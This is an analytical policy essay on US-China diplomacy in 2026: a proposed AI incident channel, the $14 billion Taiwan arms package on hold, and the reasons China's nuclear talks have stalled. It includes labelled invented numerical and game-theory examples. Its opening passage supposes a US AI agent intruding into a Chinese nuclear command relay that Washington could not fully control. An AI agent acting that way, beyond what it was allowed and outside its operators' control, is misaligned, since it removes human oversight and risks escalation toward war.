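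A government could also use the channel to lie. Suppose Chinese officers think there is a 20% chance that Washington ordered the intrusion. If an innocent Washington would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time, a denial lowers that chance only to about 19%. A claim that the officers can test is worth more. Say Washington announces that it has shut the agent down, and the activity stops. If this would happen 90% of the time after an accident but only 30% of the time after a deliberate attack, because an attacker would not want to give up its access, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to about 8%:

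(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08

These figures are invented, but they show why the message should contain facts that Chinese engineers can check themselves, and how much depends on what the officers believed beforehand. If the officers had started at 60%, as they might during a blockade of Taiwan, the same evidence would leave them at 33%, which is still high for a possible attack on a nuclear command system.

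A liar could deliberately stop the activity after planting something else in the relay, so the Chinese engineers in the scenario keep the relay disconnected. A message from the other side can justify delaying retaliation without justifying lower defenses. The channel would speed up deception more than it would enable it, because a government could also deceive its rival through an embassy or a press conference.

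The third objection, that a message could expose a weakness, is the hardest to answer. If Beijing asked about the relay, Washington would learn that the relay mattered and that Chinese software had found the agent within minutes. If Washington admitted the accident, Beijing would learn that the United States had an agent able to get in and could not fully control it. Both governments would have a reason to say nothing, especially if they thought the danger would pass without a message.

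The two governments could limit the damage by sharing only addresses, times and actions taken, and keeping the software secret. They could also agree on a single label for urgent networks that covered power grids, banks and hospitals as well as nuclear command, since Jiang wants protection for all of these. Beijing could then signal that an intrusion was dangerous without revealing that the relay carried nuclear orders. But Washington would have less reason to hurry if it thought a bank was affected, so the label would also slow its response somewhat. Some exposure is unavoidable, and a government will accept it only when it fears a mistaken war more than losing the secret.

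### Whether Beijing attached a condition about Taiwan

Beijing does not seem to have made the AI talks conditional on anything about Taiwan. When it suspended the nuclear talks in July 2024, it said they could resume only if Washington respected China's core interests. The published accounts of the AI dialogue contain no such demand. Xi asked Trump to oppose Taiwan independence on the same day in September that they discussed AI at the White House. Trump apparently did not agree, but China still announced the dialogue and the channel.

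In the clearest case, in Shenzhen, Xi said that on Taiwan the United States should "do the right thing and avoid major disruptions to China-U.S. relations." In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, this sentence is in the same long paragraph as the one on AI, with trade, drugs, illegal migration and fraud in between. Xi did not connect Taiwan and AI. His warning was general enough to cover the AI talks if Beijing later wanted to stop them, but it would also cover trade and everything else.

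The talks also went ahead despite new US technology restrictions. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. China could have cancelled the discussion of AI in response, since it argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, but it did not.

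Beijing may have had other reasons to be patient. The channel was an American proposal that did not require it to reveal anything about its nuclear forces, and Xi had called at both summits for keeping AI under human control. Trade talks were going fairly well, and another summit was due in Miami in December. Above all, Washington had not approved the large arms package that Taiwan was waiting for, so Beijing had not yet had to choose between protesting a major sale and keeping the AI dialogue.

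## The delayed Taiwan arms package and the three-power nuclear dialogue

Taiwan is waiting for a US arms package worth about $14 billion. Congress informally cleared it in January 2026, and by early December Donald Trump had neither formally submitted it nor cancelled it. During the delay, Xi Jinping joined Trump and Vladimir Putin in promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. Trump may have secured that dialogue by holding back the weapons, since Beijing had blamed arms sales when it suspended its nuclear talks with Washington in 2024, but the public evidence for this is mostly the timing.

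### What Beijing asked for

Beijing wants Washington to stop selling arms to Taiwan and to declare that it opposes the island's independence. It pursued both aims in 2025 and 2026, partly in public and partly in private.

| Date | What Beijing asked or told Washington | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Declare that the United States "opposes" independence | An unnamed person's account of a private request |
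| November 2025 | Xi explained China's position on Taiwan to Trump by phone | Chinese officials |
| May 14, 2026 | "Exercise extra caution" over Taiwan | Chinese readout |
| May 14–15 | Halt the arms sales | News reports and Trump's remarks on private talks |
| May 15 | Take "concrete actions" and never support independence | Public briefing by Wang Yi |
| May 21 | China opposes arms sales and official contacts with Taiwan | Foreign Ministry press briefing |
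| September 24 | Oppose independence | Chinese state media |
| November 19 | "Do the right thing" on Taiwan | Chinese state media |

Beijing was apparently more restrained about arms sales in public than in private. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the May summit, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), reports Xi's warning that mishandling Taiwan would lead to "clashes and even conflicts" but does not mention arms. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed the pending sale "in great detail," according to the Council on Foreign Relations. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the day before that arms sales "did not feature primarily" in that day's talks, DW reported. Both men could be right, since Rubio was describing one two-hour meeting and the two presidents spent nearly nine hours together during the visit.

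A week later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, made the objection public, saying China opposed both the arms sales and official exchanges with Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to handle Taiwan question with utmost prudence* (2026). This was China's usual position, and Trump had already said he was undecided about the package.

In May, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi claimed some progress on the issue of Taiwan independence. He said China's "impression" was that Washington "does not agree with or accept Taiwan's moving toward independence," according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). By calling it an impression, Wang avoided attributing to Trump a promise that the White House might deny.

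At the White House in September, Xi went further and urged Trump to "adhere to the correct position of opposing Taiwan independence," in Xinhua's words, which Gan and Jiang quote. Washington's position is that it does not support independence, so "adhere" implied a policy the United States did not have. If Trump had agreed, Beijing could have presented a major change in US policy as his long-held position.

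Beijing did not claim that Trump had agreed. Alexander Yui, Taiwan's representative in Washington, pointed out that neither government's statement of the summit's results mentioned Taiwan, according to IANS's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) notes that China's separate readout of the conversation did mention Taiwan, while the American fact sheet did not. China therefore reported Xi's request but was careful not to list it among what the two sides had settled.

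Beijing does not appear to have explicitly tied any of these demands to nuclear talks in public. Wang warned that mishandling Taiwan would put "the entire relationship" in jeopardy, which presumably includes nuclear talks, but also matters such as the soybean trade. In July 2024, by contrast, Lin Jian said that arms sales had spoiled the atmosphere for the arms control consultations. Because Chinese officials made the connection explicitly then, its absence in 2026 seems deliberate.

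### From informal clearance to "in abeyance"

Neither chamber of Congress has voted on the $14 billion package, though news reports often describe it as approved by Congress. Before a large sale, the State Department normally shows its plans to senior members of the committees on foreign affairs, who can object in private. They cleared this package in January. The White House has not taken the next step, which is to send the formal notice that starts a 30-day review.

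The package includes missiles, anti-drone weapons and air-defense systems, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). It would be the largest ever for Taiwan, worth more than twice as much as the 2010 package that led Beijing to cut off many of its military exchanges with Washington.

It is unclear when the delay became a deliberate hold. *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, dates the pause to after the May summit, but the package had already waited about four months by then. Trump may have been avoiding an announcement before his trip to Beijing, or the paperwork may just have been slow.

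As he left Beijing on May 15, Trump said he had heard Xi's concerns and had not decided whether to go ahead with the Taiwan arms package (Madhani, Weissert and Mistreanu, 2026, *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties*). He told reporters he had made Xi "no commitment either way" and did not want a war "9,500 miles away," according to the Council on Foreign Relations. He also said he did not want to have "somebody go independent," but insisted that US policy had not changed, according to DW.

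Trump has called the sales a "very good negotiating chip" and described the package as held "in abeyance," according to a German Marshall Fund article by Bonnie Glaser, who heads its Indo-Pacific research, and Noah Munk. Glaser and Munk consider using the sales as leverage to be at odds with the spirit of the Six Assurances.

Predictions that Trump would soon approve the arms package have been wrong so far. On June 5 he told reporters "We're looking at that," and said of Taiwan's president, William Lai, "I'll always talk to him" (Taipei Times, *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says*, 2026). In August, Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, said he expected Trump to submit the package to Congress soon and that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales (Focus Taiwan, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*, 2026). The package was still at the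 White House when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19.

### The Iran war as an explanation

The administration's official reason for the delay is that the US military needs munitions for the war with Iran. This is plausible because the package includes missiles and air-defense weapons, which a war in the Middle East uses up.

A shortage is less convincing as a reason for withholding the notice to Congress. Notifying Congress does not reduce American stocks, and deliveries usually come years later. Washington approved 66 new F-16s for Taiwan in 2019, and they were due in 2024. In September 2026, Taiwan's defense minister, Wellington Koo, could say only that they were ready for delivery. The Pentagon might still not want to promise Taiwan production capacity needed for American stocks. But a shortage would justify a late delivery date better than an indefinite delay in notifying Congress,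 and Trump's remarks about a negotiating chip point to another motive.

White House officials and their supporters also point to the sales that Trump has already approved. According to DW, the administration announced one worth about $11 billion in December 2025, which complicates any claim that Trump has given Beijing control of the policy. That sale was about ten times the combined value of the four that Washington announced between December 2023 and June 2024, before Beijing suspended the nuclear talks. Xi still hosted Trump for a state visit five months after the December announcement.

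The two packages together would total about $25 billion, so Trump may be spacing out an unusually large program rather than stopping it. Koo similarly said that existing sales were unchanged and that Taipei and Washington were still discussing individual deals. However, Beijing tends to protest when Washington announces a sale, so Trump has avoided the usual occasion for a protest by postponing the announcement, even if weapons from older contracts keep arriving.

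### Reactions in Taipei and Washington

Taiwan's government has been calm in public. In May it said Washington had not told it of any delay (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*). Koo said much the same in September. In November the deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, cited a remark by Rubio that all military sales need the same careful consideration, which makes the delay sound like ordinary caution.

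Taipei has good reasons to talk this way. An open complaint would suggest to Beijing and to Taiwanese voters that American support was weakening, and it might annoy the one person who can release the weapons. Yui was more direct than his colleagues. He went on American television to urge Washington to deliver the arms as quickly as possible, and argued that they would prevent a war rather than provoke one.

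According to IANS, CNN reported in September that Taiwan had already paid for the package. That is hard to reconcile with the missing notice to Congress, because Washington normally cannot offer Taiwan a contract for a sale this large until Congress has had 30 days to review it. The payments may have been for older orders.

Glaser and Munk think the delay is a mistake. They argue that China takes the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of American sales, "if not a veto over them." They say the delay also slows Taiwan's defense buildup, intensifies a dispute in Taipei over military spending and makes other US allies nervous. They want the administration to start notifying Congress quickly, beginning with a small group of weapons, and warn that the longer Trump waits, the angrier Beijing will be when he proceeds. This weakens the diplomatic case for the hold, because a delay that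 keeps talks going now could make the eventual sale more damaging to them.

Congress can block an arms sale after the president notifies it of the sale, but it cannot easily make him send the notice. The pending Six Assurances to Taiwan Act seeks to address this by having Congress review any pause in sales.

Other analysts expected the hold and saw it as temporary. John Dotson of the Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, told DW in May that the administration might defer new sales to avoid "roiling the waters" before Xi's September visit. After that visit, analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) linked a possible delay to the two more meetings the leaders were due to hold in 2026. Ma Chun-wei of Tamkang University in Taiwan thought neither side wanted to "break things off" before those meetings, but called further arms sales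 inevitable.

### The summit in Shenzhen

Trump wanted the three-way meeting to be about nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired in February, and he hoped to replace it with one that included China. *Trump to raise nuclear-arms cuts with Putin, Xi on Thursday* (Hunnicutt and Ward, 2026) reports that his insistence "riled" China, which was hosting a summit on trade. Six days before the meeting, a senior administration official told reporters, "We do not expect to get to any kind of agreement." Glaser told Feng that the Chinese "may feel under less pressure" to join a deal because expectations were so low.

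Trump, Xi and Putin met on November 19, the first time the leaders of all three countries had met in person. They issued the Declaration toward Peace, in which they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China, had repeated it in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

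The dialogue was new, but the leaders said very little about it. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they gave no time frame. They also made no commitment to reduce their arsenals, and the Arms Control Association found no steps toward managing nuclear risks. The rest of the declaration concerned reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and criticism of the International Criminal Court. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists nuclear risk reduction last among the main subjects.

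The mention of proliferation makes it easy for the three governments to avoid discussing their own weapons, since they could spend the meetings on North Korea or Iran. The 2023 US–China consultations similarly covered nonproliferation but revealed little about China's own forces.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but said, "We need much more than rhetoric." In AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), he said the meeting might at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

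### The demand Xi left out

Xi called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" and repeated China's long-held position that the world should eventually prohibit and destroy them. But the Arms Control Association noted that his published statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their arsenals before China joins them in arms control talks.

This could be a sign of flexibility, or a host's politeness toward guests who held the two arsenals in question. Trump's remarks suggest China had not dropped the demand. That same morning he told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building weapons, they ask whether he will reduce his own "by 2,000 weapons." He called this "a hard thing to do," although he also said a country needs only about ten.

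If Trump reported the figure correctly, it is less extreme than it sounds. The United States has about 3,700 usable warheads, so a cut of 2,000 would leave it with 1,700, nearly three times as many as China has. The United States also has more than 1,300 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. If those counted toward the cut, they would make up about two-thirds of it without reducing the usable stockpile, though Beijing would be unlikely to accept counting them.

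China's demand also concerned arms limits, whereas the leaders promised to talk about risks. Beijing met American officials in November 2023 without waiting for the United States or Russia to cut its arsenal. Xi could therefore leave the demand out of a statement in Shenzhen and raise it again if anyone proposed a cap on Chinese warheads.

### Whether the hold bought the dialogue

Trump might have promised Xi that he would hold back the weapons in return for nuclear talks. He might also have held them back to keep relations friendly, which then made it easier for Xi to agree to talks. Or Xi might have agreed anyway. The sequence of events is consistent with all three explanations.

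| Date | Taiwan arms | Nuclear diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Washington announces sales of about $11 billion | |
| January 2026 | Congress informally clears the $14 billion package | |
| February | | New START expires; Washington accuses China of a secret nuclear test |
| May | Trump says he is undecided | Trump says he discussed a nuclear arms pact with Xi |
| July | | China gives short notice of a submarine missile test |
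| September | No notice to Congress | No nuclear agreement at the White House summit |
| November | Package still on hold | Three leaders promise a dialogue |

The strongest hint of a bargain comes from May, when Trump discussed both the arms package and a nuclear pact with Xi on the same trip, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and left without deciding on the package. The visit was an obvious opportunity to make one, but the two men also discussed trade, AI, Iran and much else, and six months passed before the three leaders promised the dialogue. Trump has called the sales a bargaining chip but does not seem to have said what he got for them, which is unusual for a president who likes to publicize his deals.

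ABC News translated Xi's warning in Shenzhen as a call for the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. The word "keep" would suggest that Beijing approved of Trump's recent conduct, most obviously the hold on the arms package. But Xinhua's own English version has only "do the right thing," so the wording is weak evidence. Either way, Xi raised Taiwan in his separate meeting with Trump, and the nuclear promise came out of the meeting with Putin.

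Feng argues that Beijing wins concessions by offering to talk and threatening to stop talking. He treats the delayed package as evidence that this works, and in November he predicted that Trump would keep Taipei waiting if he wanted Xi to come to the G20 summit in Miami. On this account, Trump delayed the package to secure Xi's attendance. That is more believable than a delay in exchange for nuclear talks, because Trump plainly valued the summits and several analysts had predicted the delay on that basis. If Feng is right, the nuclear dialogue was a routine product of the summit rather than the reason for the delay.

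Past pauses in arms sales give little support to the idea that a hold produces nuclear talks. Glaser and Munk count the current delay as the fourth major disruption in 21 years, after pauses in 2005–2006, 2007–2008 and 2011–2015. The longest pause coincided with the 2014 and 2015 agreements on encounters between ships and aircraft, but it led to no agreement on nuclear weapons. No pause was in effect in January 2022, when China endorsed the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, or in November 2024, when it endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

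Xi had other reasons to accept the dialogue. It let him host the leaders of the two largest nuclear powers as an equal, and the declaration did not oblige China to reveal or limit anything. The three-way format may also have helped. Beijing had said in 2024 that Washington must create the right conditions before their bilateral consultations could resume. By joining a new dialogue that included Russia, Beijing could talk to the Americans about nuclear weapons without announcing that Washington had met those conditions.

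An explicit bargain therefore seems unlikely, although a private one could exist. A looser connection is more plausible. Announcing the $14 billion package in October would probably have damaged the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi might then have refused to endorse anything Trump could call a nuclear success. But the hold would then be only one of several things that kept relations calm, along with the trade talks and Xi's wish for stability before the 2027 Communist Party congress.

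Better evidence would have to come from inside the two governments, and neither has published it. American notes of the May conversations would show whether Xi mentioned nuclear talks when he objected to the arms sales. The date Beijing agreed to the dialogue would also help, because a decision made before May could not have been a reward for the hold that followed the summit.

Formally notifying Congress of the $14 billion sale would partly test whether the dialogue depended on the hold. If Beijing let the dialogue go ahead anyway, it would be hard to argue that the hold had been necessary. A cancellation would be more ambiguous. Beijing would lose little by canceling a dialogue with no date or agenda, so it might do so simply to register a protest, whatever its reasons for agreeing to the dialogue. Outsiders might learn even less from the small first group of weapons that Glaser and Munk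 recommend, since China has sometimes responded to modest sales with little more than a refused meeting.

Trump said in early December that he expected Xi to attend the mid-December G20 summit in Miami, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026), a Russian report on his Fox News interview. As of December 5, the summit had not taken place and the arms package was still on hold. The summit is the last of the 2026 meetings that analysts gave as reasons for the delay, so any further delay after it would need a different explanation.

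## How much of the stall Taiwan explains

Taiwan seems to explain when Beijing leaves talks better than why the nuclear talks have achieved so little. Each time China has cut off military talks over Taiwan since 2008, it has agreed within about fifteen months to restore them, although Washington never promised to stop selling arms to Taiwan. The formal nuclear consultations have not resumed in more than two years, and Chinese officials had reasons to avoid them long before the arms sales of 2024.

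### The cases side by side

| Date | US act on Taiwan | Type of talks | Beijing's response | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1992 | Sale of 150 F-16s | Five-power talks on arms sales to the Middle East | Withdrew | Nothing |
| October 2008 | $6.5 billion arms package | Military exchanges, nonproliferation meetings | Canceled or postponed them | Defense talks, February 2009 |
| January 2010 | $6.4 billion arms package | Military exchanges, arms control talks | Suspended or postponed them | Military meetings, October 2010 |
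| October 2020 | Arms sales worth $4.2 billion | Military crisis talks | Attended | No break |
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit | Military talks, cooperation on climate and crime | Canceled or suspended them | Climate talks, November 2022; military talks, January 2024 |
| December 2023 to June 2024 | Arms sales worth about $1 billion, plus $2 billion in financing | Nuclear consultations | Declined a second meeting, then announced a suspension | No formal consultations by December 2026 |
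| October 2024 | Arms sales worth up to about $2 billion | Leaders' talks on AI and nuclear weapons | Agreed on human control | No break |
| December 2025 | $11.1 billion arms package | Informal contacts on nuclear testing | Took part | No break |
| 2026 | $14 billion package on hold | AI dialogue, three-power nuclear dialogue | Agreed to both | No break |

Leaving aside the 2026 delay, Beijing broke off talks after five of the eight American acts. After the other three, the talks listed in the table went ahead, although China's defense minister refused to meet his American counterpart in November 2024.

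The value of the weapons Washington sells to Taiwan is a poor guide to whether Beijing will cut off talks, and the kind of talks matters more. China has mostly cut exchanges in which Washington wanted something from it, such as restraint in arms exports or information about its forces. It has usually kept leaders' meetings, economic talks and discussions of AI. The military crisis talks of October 2020 are an exception, since China held them even though Washington wanted them.

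Eight acts are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. The list also probably overrepresents dramatic cases, because a sale that Beijing answered with only a routine protest is easy to overlook. Counting every sale since 1992 would probably weaken the apparent link between arms sales and broken talks.

### China's other reasons for avoiding nuclear talks

In *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, Wu Riqiang (2025) of Tsinghua University in Beijing explains China's reluctance by its position as the weaker nuclear power and does not mention arms sales to Taiwan. The Americans and Soviets each feared a surprise attack, so both gained from measures that made such an attack look less likely. China mainly worried that its few weapons would not survive an attack, and a hotline could not fix that. Chinese leaders therefore put building and hiding weapons ahead of reassuring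 other countries.

China's smaller arsenal is also the basis of its demand that the United States and Russia cut first. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (April 2026) called on the largest nuclear powers to make binding, verifiable reductions that would "create the conditions" for others to join, but gave no number. In 2020, Fu Cong, then head of the ministry's arms control department, said China would join limitation talks only if the United States agreed to come down to a level similar to China's, as Lo reported in the South China Morning Post. At current estimates, that would mean giving up about 3,100 of 3,700 usable American warheads. Trump says the Chinese now mention a cut of 2,000, which would be about a third smaller. China may have softened its demand, or the number may just be a loose figure from a television interview.

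The demand concerns limits on warheads, so it is a weak reason to refuse a hotline or a launch notice.

Secrecy explains more of China's conduct. A small force depends more on hiding than a large one does, so inspections and data exchanges would be riskier for China. In the 2020 interview, Fu said American "hostile policies" meant that China had to stay somewhat ambiguous about its arsenal. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from China's State Council Information Office, gives priority to transparency about "intentions and policies." Beijing publishes its doctrine but not its warhead numbers. Secrecy is consistent with the 2023 meeting, where the Americans learned nothing new. But it does not explain why China would not return, because its diplomats had already shown that they could attend and reveal very little.

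Chinese officials also object to American missile defenses. Suppose a US first strike left China with 40 warheads able to reach the United States. A defense that stopped half of them would let 20 through, which should be enough to deter any president. If it stopped 95%, only two would get through, and China would need 400 surviving warheads to land 20. Chinese planners might therefore want many more missiles even if they doubted the defense would work that well.

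*What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (Zhang, 2026) describes Golden Dome, which the United States is building, as a layered missile defense with interceptors in space. China's Foreign Ministry urged "the relevant country" to stop developing such systems in its April 2026 paper. But according to Perry World House, Trump announced the project in January 2025, six months after China suspended the talks. Older American defenses could have influenced that decision, though Beijing did not mention them when it announced the suspension.

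The last explanation is distrust of American aims. Wu traces it to the test ban treaty of 1963, which Washington, London and Moscow tried to get China to join before it had tested a bomb. When the comprehensive ban came in 1996, China had 45 tests to learn from and the United States had 1,050. Many Chinese officials concluded that the strong powers finish their own work before writing rules for everyone else. The November 2025 white paper, in the version carried by the State Council Information Office, accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority." The Arms Control Association's *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China* describes a narrower suspicion in Beijing that Washington wants to constrain only Chinese weapons.

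Washington has given Beijing some grounds for this. In February 2026, it let New START lapse because it did not want limits that left China out, according to Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*.

Each government also judges the other by a standard it thinks it meets itself. Zhao (2026), a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that Chinese analysts ask whether a country would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it plans to win a nuclear war, and they think the United States fails on both counts. American officials deny planning to win a nuclear war and point to a Chinese buildup that Beijing has not explained. Many American strategists expect China to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing a conventional war. Zhao sees "little foreseeable prospect" of arms control agreements and recommends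 smaller steps on transparency, signaling and restraint.

Even these explanations partly involve Taiwan. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, the Chinese government believes that a stronger nuclear force will make American officials treat China as a peer and stop challenging its core interests, of which Taiwan is the most important. If so, China is expanding its nuclear force partly because of Taiwan. Ending US arms sales to the island would then remove one of Beijing's complaints, but Beijing would still have its reason for the buildup.

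### The no-first-use treaty

China's proposal for nuclear talks is a treaty in which the five NPT nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. China sent the other four a draft in January 1994, and exchanged no-first-use pledges with Russia that year. In 1998, China and the United States declared that they would not aim nuclear weapons at each other, a smaller promise that either could reverse by retargeting its missiles.

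The latest version of China's proposed no-first-use treaty is in the *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The treaty would have no end date and allow no reservations, but a member could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The paper proposes no inspections, and it offers a joint political statement as an alternative to a treaty.

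A promise not to use nuclear weapons first would matter most in a war over Taiwan. The United States could no longer threaten to use them if it were losing a conventional war there, while China would be repeating a pledge it has already made. The Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) argues that Beijing designed the proposal to strain American alliances, since allies such as Japan rely partly on that threat. Pacific Forum (2025) warns that a country with stronger conventional forces might be tempted to attack if it had no nuclear response to fear. It also says Beijing uses the proposal to distract from its buildup.

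American officials also doubted China's sincerity. In May 2024, Bonnie Jenkins of the State Department asked senators "how sincere" the Chinese were, according to Salisbury CND's *The NPT* (2024). A discussion would have been one way to find out, since Beijing could have explained why a policy of only retaliating requires hundreds of new silos. Either an answer or a refusal to give one would have been informative.

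The timing of the proposal complicates the Taiwan explanation. The UN record dates the paper July 12, 2024, five days before Beijing suspended the bilateral consultations over arms sales, saying the political atmosphere was too poor for such talks. In the paper, China said it was ready for "in-depth discussions" on nuclear weapons among the five powers, which include the United States. The offer committed Beijing to little, because Washington was unlikely to accept the proposed treaty. Still, it suggests that Beijing objected to the format and American agenda of the bilateral talks as well as to the arms sales.

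### What would happen if the sales stopped

The explanations differ in what they imply about a halt in arms sales, so the record offers a rough test of each.

| Main reason for avoiding nuclear talks | What Beijing would probably do after a halt | The record |
|---|---|---|
| Arms sales to Taiwan | Return to formal bilateral talks within months | No formal talks in 2026, despite the hold |
| Smaller arsenal | Discuss risks but refuse limits | Met in 2023 without American cuts; has accepted no cap on its warheads |
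| Secrecy | Attend but reveal little | Did so in 2023 |
| Missile defense | Keep building and demand limits on interceptors | Kept building, but joined the three-power dialogue despite Golden Dome |
| Wish for a no-first-use treaty | Press for the treaty and perhaps refuse talks without it | Kept proposing it, but accepted the three-power dialogue without it |
| Distrust of American aims | Wait for the wider relationship to improve | Military talks returned around summits; formal nuclear talks have not |

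Trump's hold on the $14 billion package is the closest thing to an experiment on whether arms sales caused the stall. As of late October 2026, Washington had not approved an arms sale to Taiwan since the previous December, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026). If arms sales had been the main obstacle, the bilateral consultations should have been among the easiest talks to restart during this lull. China instead agreed to a three-power dialogue with no date or agenda.

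That is moderate evidence against arms sales being the main reason for the stall. Sales were only paused, and Beijing may be saving the bilateral talks for a permanent concession. The pause could also have made the three-power promise easier. But the informal contacts on nuclear testing took place after Washington had approved its largest arms sale to Taiwan up to that point, so some nuclear discussion was possible without any concession.

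No single reason explains every row. China's smaller arsenal and its secrecy best explain what it will accept once talks begin, while distrust and the state of the wider relationship better explain when it agrees to talk. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, published on the day of the suspension, Zhao (2024) described an increasingly clear message from Chinese officials that the two countries should stabilize their political relationship before addressing nuclear issues. Ending arms sales to Taiwan would help stabilize the relationship, but tariffs, chip restrictions and American alliances would remain.

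### Cause, pretext and lever

Taiwan is a cause of the stall if Beijing would have held the talks without the US arms sales to Taiwan. It is a pretext if Beijing would have refused anyway and cited Taiwan because that reason was easier to defend. It is a bargaining lever if Beijing is willing to talk but stays away to win a concession.

In 2008 and 2010, China stopped ongoing exchanges within days of notice of a US arms sale to Taiwan and later restored them, which suggests that the sales caused those suspensions. In 2024, the arms sales look more like a pretext, because China had already declined a second nuclear meeting by May 1 and did not publicly blame arms sales until July. The 2024 suspension does not look much like an attempt to gain leverage, because Beijing never named a specific concession that Washington could make.

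Beijing's demand seems to have been clearer in September 2026. It reportedly warned Washington that it would call off Xi's visit if Trump approved the $14 billion arms package, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). Trump did not approve the package, and the visit went ahead. The report does not identify who received the warning, and the threat concerned a summit rather than nuclear talks. If the report is accurate, though, Beijing used Xi's visit to influence an arms sale, much as Feng argues.

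All three motives can be present at once. An official could be sincerely angry about an arms sale, have expected little from the talks, and still hope that Washington would offer something to restart them.

### Charging for attendance

A small invented example shows why Beijing might expect to be paid. Suppose a year of nuclear talks is worth 10 points to Washington and 2 to Beijing. Holding back an arms package costs Washington 6 points and gives Beijing 8. Counting from a year with a sale and no talks, the results are:

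| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Sale, no talks | 0 | 0 |
| Sale and talks | 10 | 2 |
| Hold and talks | 4 | 10 |
| Hold, no talks | −6 | 8 |

If Beijing says it will attend only in return for a hold, Washington does better by agreeing, because it gets 4 points instead of 0. Beijing would gain 2 points by attending without a hold, so Washington might suspect a bluff. But Beijing could reasonably give up those 2 points this year for a chance of 8 extra points next year. Staying away is worthwhile if it raises the chance that Washington agrees to a hold next year by more than 2 ÷ 8, or 25 percentage points. If Beijing valued the talks at 6 points instead of 2, the increase would have to exceed 75 percentage points, and the threat would be much harder to believe.

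If Washington concedes, Beijing also learns that Washington values the talks at 6 points or more. The next year, Beijing could ask for another hold plus a statement that the United States opposes Taiwan independence. If the statement took 3 more points from Washington, it would still come out 1 point ahead and might concede again. Washington could do better by refusing until Beijing stopped expecting concessions, but it would go without talks in the meantime, perhaps during a crisis.

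The example assumes that Beijing gets little from the talks. That could change after a serious accident, or if the Chinese government became more worried about one. The example also has no column for Taiwan, which would lose from every hold.

### Beijing's case for linking them

Chinese officials have a serious reply to the charge that they are holding nuclear safety hostage. In their view, discussing nuclear weapons without discussing Taiwan is artificial, because a war over Taiwan is the most likely way for China and the United States to end up using those weapons on each other. If arms sales make that war more likely, they could do more harm than a hotline does good. Rust (2025) notes in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* that Beijing has long insisted that nuclear issues should not be separated from the wider relationship. Wu recalls that the United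 States made nuclear threats against China during the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, before China had nuclear weapons of its own.

Taiwan and nuclear risk are connected, and a blockade of the island would also make false alarms more believable. That is a reason for more contact about nuclear risks when tension over Taiwan is high, but Beijing has tended to cut contact at those times. It could acknowledge the connection by putting Taiwan on the agenda of the nuclear talks instead of canceling them.

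The reply also depends on the weapons making war more likely, which Taipei and Washington dispute. Wang Ting-yu, a senior lawmaker in Taiwan's ruling party, told AFP that the pending sale would be a warning to Beijing that it would not face "Taiwan alone" if it attacked, eNCA reports. If the weapons deter an invasion, ending the sales could raise the risk of nuclear war. Nobody can settle this from the record, because both sides can cite the peace since 1979 as evidence for their own policy.

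### What Washington and Beijing could do

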